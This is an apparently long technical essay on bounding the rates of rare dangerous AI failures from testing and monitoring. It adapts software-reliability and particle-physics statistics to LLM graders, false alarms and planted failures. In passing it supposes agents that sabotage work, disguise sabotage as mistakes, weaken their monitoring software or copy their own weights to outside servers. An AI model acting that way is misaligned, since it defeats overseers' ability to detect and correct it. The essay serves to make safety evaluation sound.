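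A more favourable prior helps less than one might expect, because the resulting confidence comes almost entirely from the prior and not from the test. Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer would have to believe beforehand to give a program an even chance of lasting a million hours after 1,000 hours of failure-free testing. In two of their solutions, the observer already puts the chance at 45.8% and 49.9% respectively before the test.

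In the same year, Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 10^10 hours. The expected wait for the first failure is 1,141,550 years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000. They add that such systems usually cost too much to test more than ten copies. A proper statistical test would take even longer, because one failure is very little evidence.

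Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but are quick to test. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing to meet the same requirement, while one that receives a single input a month needs 16 days. Testers can run many copies of an AI model at once, so a model that a government consults once a month might be easy to test on far more inputs than it is expected to receive. A popular chatbot lacks this advantage because the company also runs many copies at once to serve its customers.

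Adding a separate monitor to a model gets round this problem only if their failures are close to independent. If each fails once in a million uses and the failures are fully independent, both will fail together once in a trillion uses. Butler and Finelli examined the same assumption for systems in which several versions of a program vote on each output. In one of their examples, a single version fails at a rate of 10^(−5) an hour, so independence would put joint failures at around 10^(−10). If the true joint rate were 10^(−7), engineers would most likely see no joint failure in a hundred years of testing, and they would underestimate the rate by a factor of about a thousand. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found many more coincident errors than independence predicts.

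Fixing each failure as it appears does not solve the problem either. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures from the debugging of a command and control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. The likely reason is that faults which cause frequent failures show up early, leaving the rare ones, so each repair improves reliability less than the last. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way Littlewood and Strigini saw to gain confidence in the repaired program was to run it for a long time again. The same applies to a developer who finds one dangerous response in 100,000 and retrains the model to remove it, because the other 99,999 trials tested the model as it was before retraining.

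Neither argument depends on a fixed limit to what testing can show. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that others had credited them with hard numerical limits, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had meant only to show how much testing each claim requires, so that readers could judge whether it was practical. By 2011 fast, cheap computers had made very large simulated tests feasible, and doubts shifted to matters such as whether the test equipment and the procedure for recognising failures were completely trustworthy. A test of 300 billion AI trials would raise the same doubt about recognising failures, since humans could read only a tiny fraction of the results.

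Testing without failures can support modest reliability requirements. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) calculates that 4,602 demands without a failure give 99% confidence in a failure probability below one in 1,000, if the tests are representative and failure detection is perfect. The paper also describes the licensing of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor, where the main protection software was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. The experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a second layer of protection and reduced the reliance on the software. Later testing supported the weaker requirement.

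### The worst prior consistent with the evidence

Bayesians reply to the infeasibility arguments that testing need not be the only evidence. Engineers usually know something about how a system was built, and Bayes' theorem can combine this knowledge with a failure-free test. But when the data contain few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior distribution over failure rates, and nobody can justify a complete distribution.

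Conservative Bayesian inference requires an assessor to state only one or two beliefs that the evidence supports. The method then finds the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the least favourable answer. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* uses a version for independent trials, which works as follows when a test has no failures.

1. The assessor states a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious target ε. Nothing further about the shape of the prior is necessary.

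2. The assessor chooses the claim to support, which is that the failure rate is below some larger value p.

3. The method places all of the favourable probability, θ, exactly at ε. Of all the rates that meet the target, this one makes a clean test least likely, so the system gets the least possible credit for passing.

4. It places the remaining probability, 1 − θ, just above p. There the claim is false, but only just, so a bad system has the best possible chance of passing the test.

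5. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the claim is true after n clean trials. With the Poisson approximation for a clean test, this is

confidence = θ · e^(−nε) / [θ · e^(−nε) + (1 − θ) · e^(−np)]

Suppose a developer is 90% sure that a model's failure rate is at most 1 in a million and wants to claim that it is below 1 in 100,000. After 100,000 clean trials, e^(−nε) is 0.905 and e^(−np) is 0.368, so the confidence in the claim is (0.9 × 0.905) / (0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.368), or 95.7%. Unlike the rule of three, this calculation gives a probability that the claim is true, given the prior. The number of clean trials needed for 95% confidence varies greatly with θ.

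| Prior probability that the rate is at most 1 in a million | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence in a rate below 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 571,000 |
| 50% | 327,000 |
| 90% | 83,000 |

The rule of three requires 300,000 trials for the same limit, so a conservative assessor can need either more or less testing than a classical one. The same pattern appears in the road-testing paper on self-driving cars. A classical test needs 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that the cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. An assessor who is 90% sure that the cars are a hundred times safer than humans needs 69 million, and one who is only 10% sure needs 476 million.

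A single failure can undo most of the benefit of a strong prior. The paper's method allows for observed failures, but the developer must then specify a lowest possible failure rate. If the developer above sets this at 1 in a billion and sees one failure, the number of trials needed for 95% confidence rises from 83,000 to about a million. The worst prior now puts the favourable 90% of the probability at 1 in a billion. A failure is extremely unlikely at that rate, so seeing one shifts most of the probability to the dangerous alternative. One failure raises the classical requirement only from 300,000 trials to 474,000.

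No amount of failure-free testing can support a claim that the failure rate is below ε, because the worst-case prior puts no probability there. In the example, a rate of 1 in a million would still mean 1,000 expected failures in a billion uses. To claim a rate below 1 in 100 billion, the developer would need prior confidence in an even lower rate. Being 90% sure before testing that the rate is at most 1 in a trillion would reduce the test from 300 billion trials to 83 billion. With 95% prior confidence, no test would be necessary. Prior evidence can reduce the testing needed for moderate claims, but extreme claims have to rest almost entirely on it, which is much the same difficulty that Littlewood and Strigini found in 1993.

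### Believing that a failure is impossible

An assessor may instead believe that the system contains no dangerous fault. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) point out in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that the assurance from this belief does not weaken as deployment gets longer. If the probability that a program has no dangerous fault is 90%, the probability that it never fails dangerously is at least 90%, however often people use it.

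Failure-free testing improves on this figure by an amount that depends on how often the program would fail if it had a fault. One clean trial practically rules out a fault that would cause failure on nearly every use, and a fault that would almost never cause failure hardly matters. The worst case is a failure rate in between, low enough for the program to pass the test but high enough to cause failures later. With a 50% prior probability of no fault and a year of failure-free operation, Strigini and Povyakalo put the worst-case probability of another failure-free year above 80%. But if deployment is 10,000 times as long as the test, as with 100,000 trials and a billion uses, their formula gives a worst-case probability of failure-free deployment barely above the original 50%.

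Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, use the same kind of prior for an underwater robot and derive a simple upper bound on the average probability of a catastrophic failure:

[(1 − θ) / (θ · (n + 1))] · (1 − 1/(n + 1))^n

Here θ is the prior probability that the failure is impossible. For θ = 0.9 and 100,000 clean trials, the bound is about 4 in 10 million, or 400 expected failures in a billion uses. In the worst case, this is an average over a 96% chance that the system never fails and a 4% chance that it fails on average once every 100,000 uses, which would mean 10,000 failures in a billion uses.

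The method is also conservative only for the specific claim it is used to assess. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows that the worst prior for the probability of a run of uses without failure differs from the worst prior for a limit on the failure rate. An assessor who wants both figures has to do a separate calculation for each.

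### What the prior could rest on for an AI model

The prior has to come from evidence other than the failure-free trials, or the assessor would count those trials twice. For self-driving cars, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* suggests using simulations and checks on separate safety systems, such as one that brings the vehicle to a safe stop. These systems can be fairly simple and need not use machine learning, so engineers can verify them with conventional methods that don't work for the car's learned parts.

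An AI agent could have a similar safeguard. If the feared failure is that it deletes a company's backups, strong prior confidence might come from a permission system that requires a human to approve every deletion. The assessor would then need evidence about the permission system and the people who use it, and much less about the model. Such a safeguard is harder to find against dangerous advice, because the harm comes from the model's words and the filter that checks them is often another learned model.

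For the model itself, a developer might point to a good record with earlier models. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, if all n earlier products met the requirement, and the assessor started with no opinion about the method that produced them, the probability that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight would therefore justify the 90% in the example above. But the developer would have to know that all eight models had failure rates of at most 1 in a million, which by the rule of three takes 3 million failure-free trials per model. The new model would also have to resemble the old ones in whatever affects the risk. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity for ordinary software, and a new AI model often differs from its predecessor in size, training and ability.

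Expert opinion is a poor substitute for such a record. Strigini and Povyakalo note that people tend to judge probabilities well only when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Experts on critical software see few products and rarely learn their true failure rates. The same is surely true of experts on catastrophic AI failures.

Strigini and Povyakalo also suggest relying on checks that are known to catch a high percentage of faults. AI developers could estimate this percentage by training dangerous behaviours into some models and counting how many of them reviewers find. The estimate would be useful only if planted behaviours are about as hard to find as those that arise by accident.

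## Separating real failures from false alarms

The upper limits in the last section assume that testers count every failure and nothing else. But testers can't read a million transcripts (records of what a model or agent said and did), so they usually have an automatic grader, often another language model, flag the suspicious ones first. The grader will flag some harmless transcripts and miss some dangerous ones. Premise 3 therefore holds only if testers can correct for both kinds of error, as particle physicists routinely do for their detectors.

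### Signal, background and efficiency

Physicists call the events they are looking for *signal* and the events they count by mistake *background*. Let s be the expected number of real failures in a test, ε the detection efficiency (the fraction of real failures that the grader flags) and b the expected number of false alarms. The number of flagged transcripts, n, then has a Poisson distribution with mean

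εs + b

This follows from the earlier results on marking and superposition if real failures and false alarms are independent Poisson counts and the grader catches each real failure independently with probability ε.

The corresponding estimate of the number of real failures is (n − b)/ε. In one of Barlow's examples, a perfectly efficient experiment records 12 events against an expected background of 3.4, so the estimated signal is 8.6. The standard deviation of this estimate is √12, or about 3.5, not √8.6, because the number of background events varies from one experiment to the next, and subtracting the average of 3.4 does not remove this variation.

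In a test for sabotage, the background of false alarms has at least two parts. The grader sometimes misreads a harmless transcript, such as a model's story about a saboteur. Agents also make honest mistakes that look like sabotage, such as deleting the wrong file. *Objective Bayesian analysis of counting experiments with correlated sources of background* (Casadei, Grunwald and colleagues, 2015) covers the case where the estimates of several backgrounds share an uncertainty. Suppose testers expect 6 ± 2 grader errors and 4 ± 1 honest mistakes. If the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, the total is 10 ± 2.2. If both estimates depend on the same guess about how many tasks involve coding, they may be too high or too low together, and the total is 10 ± 3.

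Suppose the grader flags 12 of a million transcripts, the testers expect exactly 10 false alarms, and the grader detects half of all real failures. A Poisson count with a mean of 19.4 has a 5% chance of being 12 or lower, so 19.4 is the 95% upper limit on the total mean. Subtracting the 10 expected false alarms leaves at most 9.4 detected failures, or 18.9 real ones, which is about 1 in 53,000 transcripts. With a perfect grader and no failures, the limit would have been 1 in 333,000. The best estimate is 4 real failures with a standard deviation of 7, so the test gives no reason to think any sabotage took place, but it cannot rule out 18 cases.

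False alarms also reduce the benefit of extending a test. Without them, a hundred times as many failure-free transcripts would lower the upper limit on the failure rate by a factor of 100. With 10 false alarms per million transcripts and no real failures, a typical test of a million transcripts has 10 flags and gives an upper limit of 7.0 detected failures per million. A typical test of 100 million has 1,000 flags and gives a limit of 0.54 per million, lower by a factor of only 13.

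### Measuring the background and the efficiency

Physicists often measure the background in a *control region*, a set of data that should contain no signal. If the signal would appear as a peak at a certain mass, they can count events at slightly higher and lower masses. *The uniformly most powerful test of statistical significance for counting-type experiments* (Fleysher et al., 2003) describes two other methods. One is a second observation in which only background can appear and all other conditions are the same. The other is a computer simulation of the experiment with the new phenomenon switched off.

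AI testers could estimate b by running the grader on transcripts from an older model that they trust, or on tasks that offer no opportunity for sabotage, but keeping all other conditions the same is hard. An older model will probably make more honest mistakes than the new one, so testers who use it will overestimate b, subtract too much and report a limit that is too low, which makes the new model look safer than the evidence warrants.

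The count from the control region also has Poisson variation. If the estimate of 10 false alarms comes from 10 flags in a million control transcripts, its standard deviation is 3.2, and the true value could easily be 7 or 13. The limit on real failures would be 24.9 with b = 7 and 12.9 with b = 13. A control region ten times as large, with 100 flags, would reduce the standard deviation of the estimate to 1.0 and narrow the range of limits to between 16.9 and 20.9.

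Barlow gives two methods for including such an uncertainty in the limit itself. In the first, for each value of s, the analyst uses the value of b that best fits the data. In the second, the analyst averages over the possible values of b, a Bayesian method that requires a prior for b.

Fleysher and colleagues test whether there is any signal, using an exact test that works even for very small counts. If there was no sabotage, each of the 22 flags in the example was equally likely to fall in the test or in the control region of the same size. The probability that 12 or more fell in the test is then 42%, so the exact test shows no sign of sabotage. A safety case also needs an upper limit on the excess, because failing to find an excess is not evidence that it is small.

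Testers can estimate the grader's efficiency by planting failures among the transcripts and counting how many it flags. This is a binomial count, like the one in Barlow's positron example. If the grader finds 50 of 100 planted failures, the 95% lower limit on its efficiency is about 41%, which raises the limit on real failures from 18.9 to about 23. If it finds 5 of 10, the lower limit is 22% and the limit on real failures is 42. Each of these limits on real failures combines two limits that can each be wrong 5% of the time, so it is only guaranteed to hold with 90% confidence. Like dangerous behaviours trained into a model, planted failures may also be easier to spot than real ones, especially if the model hides its sabotage well.

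Testing more transcripts does not reduce an error that affects all of them in the same way. Suppose testers know the false-alarm rate, 10 per million, only to within 10%. In a test of a million transcripts, the expected number of false alarms is then uncertain by 1, which is small next to the Poisson variation of about 3. In a test of 100 million, it is uncertain by 100, while the Poisson variation is only about 32. With this error, testers cannot reliably detect a failure rate much below 1 in a million, however many transcripts they test. Barlow warns that such an error cannot be estimated from the main data, so testers have to look for it separately. He suggests loosening the selection criteria as one check. The experiment will then record more signal and more background, but the result should still agree with the first one after correction for the new values of ε and b.

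### Fewer alarms than expected

Subtracting the expected background can give an impossible limit when the count is well below that background. In his 2003 talk, Barlow considers an experiment that records no events. If the expected background was 0.2, subtraction lowers the limit on the signal from 3.0 to 2.8. If it was 3.1, the limit becomes −0.1, but the expected number of real events cannot be negative.

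The arithmetic is correct. A 95% limit may be false in 5% of experiments, and an experiment with a background of 3.1 and no signal sees no events 4.5% of the time. The physicist therefore knows that this limit is one of the false ones. Barlow argues for publishing it anyway, because if there is no signal, about half of all experiments will give a negative estimate, and publishing only the positive ones would make the average over many experiments too high. But this is little help to someone who has only one experiment and must decide whether a system is safe.

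Feldman and Cousins, in *A Unified Approach to the Classical Statistical Analysis of Small Signals*, avoid impossible limits by changing the rule for which counts are compatible with a given s. For each s, they list compatible counts, adding one at a time until the total probability reaches the chosen confidence level. The interval they report contains every s whose list includes the observed count.

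The difference comes from the order in which they add the counts. For each count, they divide its probability under s by its probability under the non-negative value of s that fits it best, then add the counts with the highest ratio first. In their example, b is 3 and s is 0.5, so a count of zero has a probability of 3.0% and a count of seven has a probability of 3.9%. But a count of zero is unlikely under any s. Its best fit is s = 0, which gives it a probability of 5.0%, so its ratio is 0.61. A count of seven would have a probability of 14.9% if s were 4, so its ratio is only 0.26. Zero is therefore added before seven, even though it is less probable. The resulting interval is never empty, and for Barlow's puzzle its upper end at 95% confidence is 1.63.

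The method also prevents a more common mistake, which Feldman and Cousins call flip-flopping. A physicist who reports an upper limit when the result is small and a two-sided range when it is large can end up with 90% intervals that contain the true value only 85% of the time. A developer who reports an upper limit after a good test and a best estimate with error bars after a bad one makes the same mistake. Feldman and Cousins's method switches between the two kinds of interval automatically.

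Some physicists still object to the Feldman–Cousins limit for zero events. The limit is 3.09 if no background was expected and falls as the expected background rises, so an experiment with a high background gets a better limit than a clean one for the same count. *A stronger classical definition of Confidence Limits* argues that a count of zero shows that there were no signal events and no background events. Only the first fact bears on the signal, so the limit should be the same whatever the expected background. *Confronting classical and Bayesian confidence limits to examples* objects that such background-dependent limits do not measure the precision of the experiment.

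Feldman and Cousins reply that critics misread a confidence interval as a statement about how probable each value of s is, given the data. But they recommend that an experiment with fewer events than expected also report its sensitivity, which is the average limit that experiments like it would obtain if there were no signal. Someone who expected 3.5 events and saw 2 would report a 90% limit of 2.7 and a sensitivity of 4.6.

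The CLs method meets the objection by dividing the probability of seeing n or fewer events from signal and background together by the probability of seeing n or fewer from background alone. It excludes a value of s at 95% confidence if this ratio is below 5%. For zero events, the ratio is e^(−(s+b)) / e^(−b). As *The Signal Estimator Limit Setting Method* shows, this reduces to e^(−s), so the background drops out and the upper limit on s is 3.0, as in the rule of three. Barlow thinks CLs has little statistical justification, but notes that it has intuitive appeal and that physicists use it widely.

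The table compares the 95% upper limits on detected failures. The second case is Barlow's comparison, and the last two use the million transcripts with different backgrounds.

| Observed and expected background | Subtraction | Feldman–Cousins | CLs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 observed, 3.1 expected | −0.1 | 1.63 | 3.00 |
| 3 observed, 3.4 expected | 4.35 | 4.86 | 5.21 |
| 12 observed, 10 expected | 9.4 | 10.3 | 10.0 |
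| 12 observed, 15 expected | 4.4 | 5.7 | 7.2 |

Barlow accepts all the methods, provided that physicists say which one they used and give the raw numbers. The choice matters more in a safety case, because the developer, who wants a low limit, may also estimate the background. *Calorimeter-Based Triggers at the ATLAS Detector for Searches for Supersymmetry* (2012) points out that with plain subtraction, experimenters can improve their result after the fact by raising their estimate of the background. In the last two rows of the table, raising the estimate from 10 to 15 cuts the subtraction limit by more than half, but the CLs limit by only about a quarter. The CLs limit also can never fall below 3.0, however large a background the developer claims. CLs is therefore the better choice when the reader of a safety case cannot check b independently.

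### Reading instead of subtracting

Physicists subtract the expected background because they often cannot tell which events are real. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physicists* (Prosper, 2016) uses the example of the 17 events from which one of the two teams that discovered the top quark made its case in 1995. The expected background was 3.8 events, and the probability of background alone producing 17 or more is less than one in a million. About 13 of the events were probably top quarks, but the count does not show which ones. Casadei and colleagues note that if physicists knew the source of each event, they could keep separate lists. They compare the usual situation to a Geiger counter, which clicks for each decay but does not show which isotope produced it.

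A transcript contains much more information than a click. A reviewer can read all 12 flagged transcripts in an afternoon and may find, for example, that the grader flagged a short story as a plan. If all 12 are clearly false alarms, the count of real failures is zero and there is no background left to subtract, so at 50% efficiency the limit falls from 18.9 to 6.0. If the reviewer finds two real failures, the limit is 12.6, but explaining those two cases of sabotage is probably more important than the limit.

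Whether reviewers read the flagged transcripts also affects how strict the grader should be. Suppose a looser setting raises the grader's efficiency from 50% to 80% and the expected false alarms from 10 to 40. If reviewers only subtract the expected false alarms from the number of flags, and the two are equal, the upper limit on real failures rises slightly, from 13.9 to 15.1. If they read every flagged transcript and find no real failures, the looser setting lowers the limit from 6.0 to 3.7, but they have to read about 30 more transcripts.

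Reviewers can also wrongly clear a real failure, so the efficiency has to allow for this. If they recognise 80% of the real failures that reach them, the overall efficiency is 40% and the limit after 12 cleared transcripts is 7.5. Reviewers may also be biased. Barlow describes how physicists who get an unexpected result look for a mistake in their analysis, usually find one, and keep fixing mistakes until the result agrees with the accepted theory, even though other mistakes may remain. A developer's staff may similarly search each flagged transcript for an innocent explanation but never recheck the transcripts that the grader passed. Physicists guard against this bias by fixing their selection criteria before they look at the data. Testers can do the same, and they can also mix planted failures into the flagged transcripts without telling the reviewers.

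Reading transcripts is less reliable for judging what the agent was trying to do. Suppose an agent asked to repair a program deletes a test that the program kept failing. The transcript shows the deletion, but it may not show whether the agent misunderstood the task or wanted to hide a fault. Any explanation the agent wrote may be incomplete or false, and a capable saboteur would try to make its sabotage look like a mistake.

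The simplest solution is to define the failure by its outcome. A company loses its backups whether or not the agent meant to delete them, so a safety case about lost backups can count every such deletion. If the safety case is about sabotage, a cautious tester counts the unclear cases as real. With nine transcripts cleared and three unclear, the limit is 15.5, not much lower than the 18.9 from subtraction.

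Testers can also go back to subtraction and compare two equally difficult sets of tasks. Mistakes in the first set would serve an aim that testers suspect the model of having, such as weakening the software that monitors it, while mistakes in the second would not. Honest mistakes should be about equally common in both, so the second set acts as a control region. Testers can therefore replace subtraction with reading when dealing with the grader's errors, but they may still need subtraction for honest mistakes.

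### Asking the same grader again

Running a grader several times on each transcript might reduce its errors. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested how much this helps. They had seven language models judge whether answers to reasoning questions matched reference answers, with each model judging each item ten times under each of three prompts. They compared the resulting 52,500 judgments with human labels.

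The repeated judgments were strongly correlated. On VerifyBench, the easier of two sets of questions, the correlation between two judgments of one item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. More repetitions would hardly help, because a model that misjudges an item once tends to misjudge it again.

Running a grader several times does little to reduce false alarms when its errors are strongly correlated across runs. Suppose that a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless transcripts and that a transcript counts as flagged only if all three runs flag it. Independent errors would produce 1 false alarm per million harmless transcripts, but with a correlation of 0.8, the model that Zhang and Martinez recommend predicts about 7,100. Repetition also does little to reduce missed failures. If a grader catches half of all real failures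 and a transcript counts as flagged when any of five runs flags it, independent runs would catch 97% of failures, but runs with the same correlation would catch only 60%.

The correlation also makes a grader's consistency a misleading guide to its error rates. Zhang and Martinez tested a binomial model that infers these rates without human labels and treats repeated judgments as independent. Under that assumption, near-unanimous votes imply that the grader is almost always right. The binomial model's 95% intervals for the rate at which graders accepted wrong answers excluded the rate computed from human labels in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and question set.

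On VerifyBench, these intervals were about twelve times narrower than those from a beta-binomial model, which allows for the correlation. The wider intervals contained the human figure in 90% of cases, but on average they covered about half of the range from 0 to 1, so we can learn little about a grader's accuracy from repeated judgments alone. Human labels help much more. Where the graders accepted right answers more often than wrong ones, labelling 10% of the items reduced the average error in the estimated share of right answers from 12 percentage points to 3. But the labelled items had almost the same share of right answers as the whole sample, and a random choice of items would have helped less.

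The correlation may be higher or lower for judging sabotage, which is a different task. If the grader reads each transcript only once, the correlation does not affect the count. But a grader may make the same mistake on many similar transcripts, such as those in which an agent uses a certain security tool. The number of false alarms then varies more than a Poisson count would.

### When one event is enough

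In some searches the background is so small that a single event is conclusive. Barlow writes that if AMS, a particle detector, records even one anticarbon nucleus, physicists will have to change their whole view of the universe. *Signal Significance in Particle Physics* notes that in 1983 a team at CERN announced the discovery of the W boson, a carrier of the weak nuclear force, from just six events, with a background the team described as "negligible".

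The closest equivalent for AI might be an agent that copies its own weights, the numbers that define the model, to an outside server without being instructed to. An honest mistake seems unlikely to produce this, and a reviewer can check the server for the copied weights. One confirmed case would refute any claim that the system cannot do this.

A single failure gives only a rough estimate of how often the system will fail. For one event and no background, the 95% interval of Feldman and Cousins runs from 0.05 to 5.14, so after one failure in a million trials the rate could be anywhere between 1 in 20 million and 1 in 195,000. A safety case that claims only a rate below 1 in 100,000 could therefore still hold, at least on paper.

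Whether a background of false alarms is negligible depends on how rare the real failures are. Suppose testers expect 0.01 false alarms and 0.001 real failures in a test. If they see one event that they cannot investigate further, the probability that it is real is 0.001/0.011, or about 9%. For the rarest catastrophes, testers need evidence about the event itself, such as server logs, because no grader is likely to have a low enough false-alarm rate.

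### Flagged and confirmed counts from real use

The same model applies when a developer monitors a system after release, but the monitor may flag too many conversations for reviewers to read. Suppose that a monitor flags 20,000 of 100 million conversations, and that reviewers read 1,000 of these at random and confirm two real failures. Reporting only those two would greatly understate the problem, because the best estimate is that 40 of the flagged conversations contain real failures, with a 95% upper limit of 126. If the monitor detects half of all failures, the upper limit on failures in all 100 million conversations is about 250.

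Only 0.2% of the flagged conversations that the reviewers read contained a real failure, but the monitor may still be a good one. Barlow points out that the purity of a selection, the fraction of selected events that are real, depends on how common real events were before selection. When failures are very rare, even an excellent monitor will produce mostly false alarms. A selection can also have high purity but low efficiency, the fraction of real events that are selected. If reviewers confirm nine out of ten flags, the monitor may be accurate, or it may flag only the most blatant failures and miss the rest.

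The limit of 250 is only as reliable as the estimate of the monitor's efficiency, which the developer has to get from planted failures. Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations is not a practical alternative. If reviewers read 3,000 of them and find no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate, which would allow 100,000 missed failures in 100 million conversations.

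Feldman and Cousins ask physicists to publish the observed count, the expected background and the factor that converts events into the quantity of interest, so that others can redo the calculation. A developer would have to publish somewhat more: how many conversations the monitor checked, how many it flagged, how many of those the reviewers read and how they chose them, how many they confirmed, cleared or left undecided, and how many planted failures the monitor and the reviewers caught.

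## Failures that share a cause

Even when graders make no mistakes, testers who calculate an upper limit from a count assume that the failures are independent. This assumption can fail because an unknown condition makes every trial in a test riskier or safer, or because one cause sets off many failures at once. Either makes the count *overdispersed*, meaning its variance is above the Poisson value, but testers have to deal with the two problems differently.

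### One rate for the whole test

In the earlier example of independent trials, half of the 10,000 trials had a failure probability of 0.00001 and half had 0.00019, and the failure count was almost exactly Poisson with mean 1. Suppose instead that all 10,000 trials share one probability, which is equally likely to be the lower or the higher value. This could happen if a coding agent relies on a tool that comes in two versions and the testers don't know which one their server has.

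The expected number of failures is now either 0.1 or 1.9, so the mean over both versions is still 1. But the variance is 1.81, which is the Poisson variance of 1 plus the variance of the expected number itself, 0.9². The chance of a test with no failures is the average of 90.5% and 15.0%, or 53%, compared with 37% for a Poisson count. The trials are no longer independent, because each result is evidence about which version of the tool is being tested. A failure on the first trial would raise the probability of the riskier version from 50% to 95%, which would make further failures more likely.

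Statisticians call this a mixed Poisson distribution. The best-known one comes from *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings* (1920), in which Greenwood and Yule investigated whether some factory workers were more prone to accidents than others. They first let the accident rate vary between workers according to a normal distribution, but rejected this because a rate cannot be negative and may lie far above the average. They then chose a skewed curve, now known as the gamma distribution, mainly because it made the algebra easy. They admitted that infinitely many other skewed curves met the same conditions and that they had no objective evidence for preferring one.

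For an AI test, let λ be the expected number of failures averaged over all the conditions in which the test might take place. In one particular test the expected number is λg, where g is a random multiplier with a mean of 1 and a variance of κ. If g has a gamma distribution, its density is proportional to g^(1/κ − 1) · e^(−g/κ). The Poisson probability of r failures for a given g is (λg)^r · e^(−λg) / r!. Multiplying the two gives another power of g times another exponential, which has a standard integral, and the result is

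P(r) = [Γ(r + 1/κ) / (r! · Γ(1/κ))] · [κλ / (1 + κλ)]^r · (1 + κλ)^(−1/κ)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. This is the negative binomial distribution. Its mean is λ and its variance is λ + κλ², where the first term is Poisson variation and the second comes from the changing rate. When κ is close to 0, the distribution is nearly Poisson, and when κ is 1, the standard deviation of the rate equals its mean.

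The probability of a clean test is (1 + κλ)^(−1/κ). Setting it to 5% gives the upper limit on λ:

λ = (20^κ − 1) / κ

| κ | Limit on λ if one condition covers the whole test | Limit on λ if testers split the trials over ten independent conditions |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 19 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 200 | 4.1 |

The last column shows the remedy, which is to split the trials evenly across ten separately drawn conditions. Favorable and unfavorable conditions then tend to cancel out, and κ for the total falls to a tenth of its value. This tightens the limit far more than running ten times as many trials under one condition, which would leave the limit on λ at 19 or 200 for the longer test.

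A test that draws only one condition gives no information about κ. Even knowing κ would not be enough to set the limit, which also depends on how often conditions are unusually favourable. For the tool with two versions, κ is 0.81 and the gamma formula gives a limit of 12.7. If the two versions' failure rates keep their ratio of 1 to 19, the true limit is 23, because half of all tests use the safer version.

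The developer needs these wider limits only if the failure rate in deployment is a new draw. If the developer releases the agent on an exact copy of the test server, customers get the same version of the tool that the testers had. The count was Poisson given that version's rate, so the rule of three still gives a valid 95% limit on the rate customers will face. It also does so when the rate depends on a hidden peculiarity in the model's weights, provided that the developer deploys those weights. But the developer needs the limit on λ if customers install the agent on their own machines with either version of the tool, or if the released model comes from a different training run than the tested one.

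When minor and severe failures depend on the same uncertain rate, testers can also learn about severe failures from minor ones. If both rates are known, the number of minor failures in a test gives no information about the number of severe ones. Suppose instead that the expected total is 20 on average, with a κ of 1, and that 5% of failures are severe. The expected number of severe failures in a test is then 1.55 if it had 30 minor failures and 0.05 if it had none. Bates and Neyman's *Contributions to the Theory of Accident Proneness* models the correlation between light and severe accidents from a similar assumption, that each person has a Poisson count of accidents with a rate that differs between people.

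### One cause, many failures

One cause can also produce many failures without changing the rate of anything else. If someone posts a phrase online that gets past an agent's safeguards, ten people may copy it. A single corrupted list of files may lead an agent to delete ten of them. An *incident* is one independent occurrence of a cause. If the number of incidents follows a Poisson distribution and each incident produces a random number of failures, the total number of failures is a compound Poisson count. Carpenter and colleagues borrowed this model from insurance to add up losses.

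Suppose a test ends with 30 failures. If they are all independent, the exact 95% confidence interval for the expected number of failures is 20 to 43. If they came from three incidents of ten failures each, the testers have only three independent observations. The interval for the expected number of incidents is then 0.6 to 8.8, or 6 to 88 failures, and even this range assumes every incident causes exactly ten.

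The total is even less certain when incidents vary in size. The variance of a compound Poisson count is the expected number of incidents times the average squared size, so testers can estimate it by summing the squares of the observed sizes. For 30 failures, the estimated standard deviation is about 5 if each failure was a separate incident, 17 if there were three incidents of ten, and 28 if one incident had 28 failures and two others had one each. The last estimate is very rough because it depends so heavily on one incident.

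A test with no failures puts an upper limit of 3.0 on the expected number of incidents, but it doesn't measure how many failures each incident causes. If incidents cause ten failures on average, the limit on expected failures is 30, ten times what the rule of three gives. That average has to be estimated from other evidence, and it may be higher in deployment than in testing because a published exploit can keep working until the developer blocks it.

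Longer tests reduce the relative spread of failure counts when failures come in clusters, but not when they have a shared rate. With 100 expected failures, the standard deviation is 10% of the mean for independent failures, 32% for incidents of ten failures each, and 100% for a shared rate with a κ of 1. With 10,000 expected failures, the figures are 1%, 3% and 100%. When a very long test gives a result that looks precise, testers should ask how many separate conditions it covered.

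In particle physics, Barlow's own field, the number of charged particles produced when two protons collide at high energy (the multiplicity) varies much more from one collision to the next than a Poisson count with the same mean. The negative binomial often fits it fairly well. Physicists have explained the extra variation in both of the ways described here. Some collisions are more violent than others, which resembles a shared rate, and particles tend to emerge in groups with a common origin, which resembles an incident with many failures.

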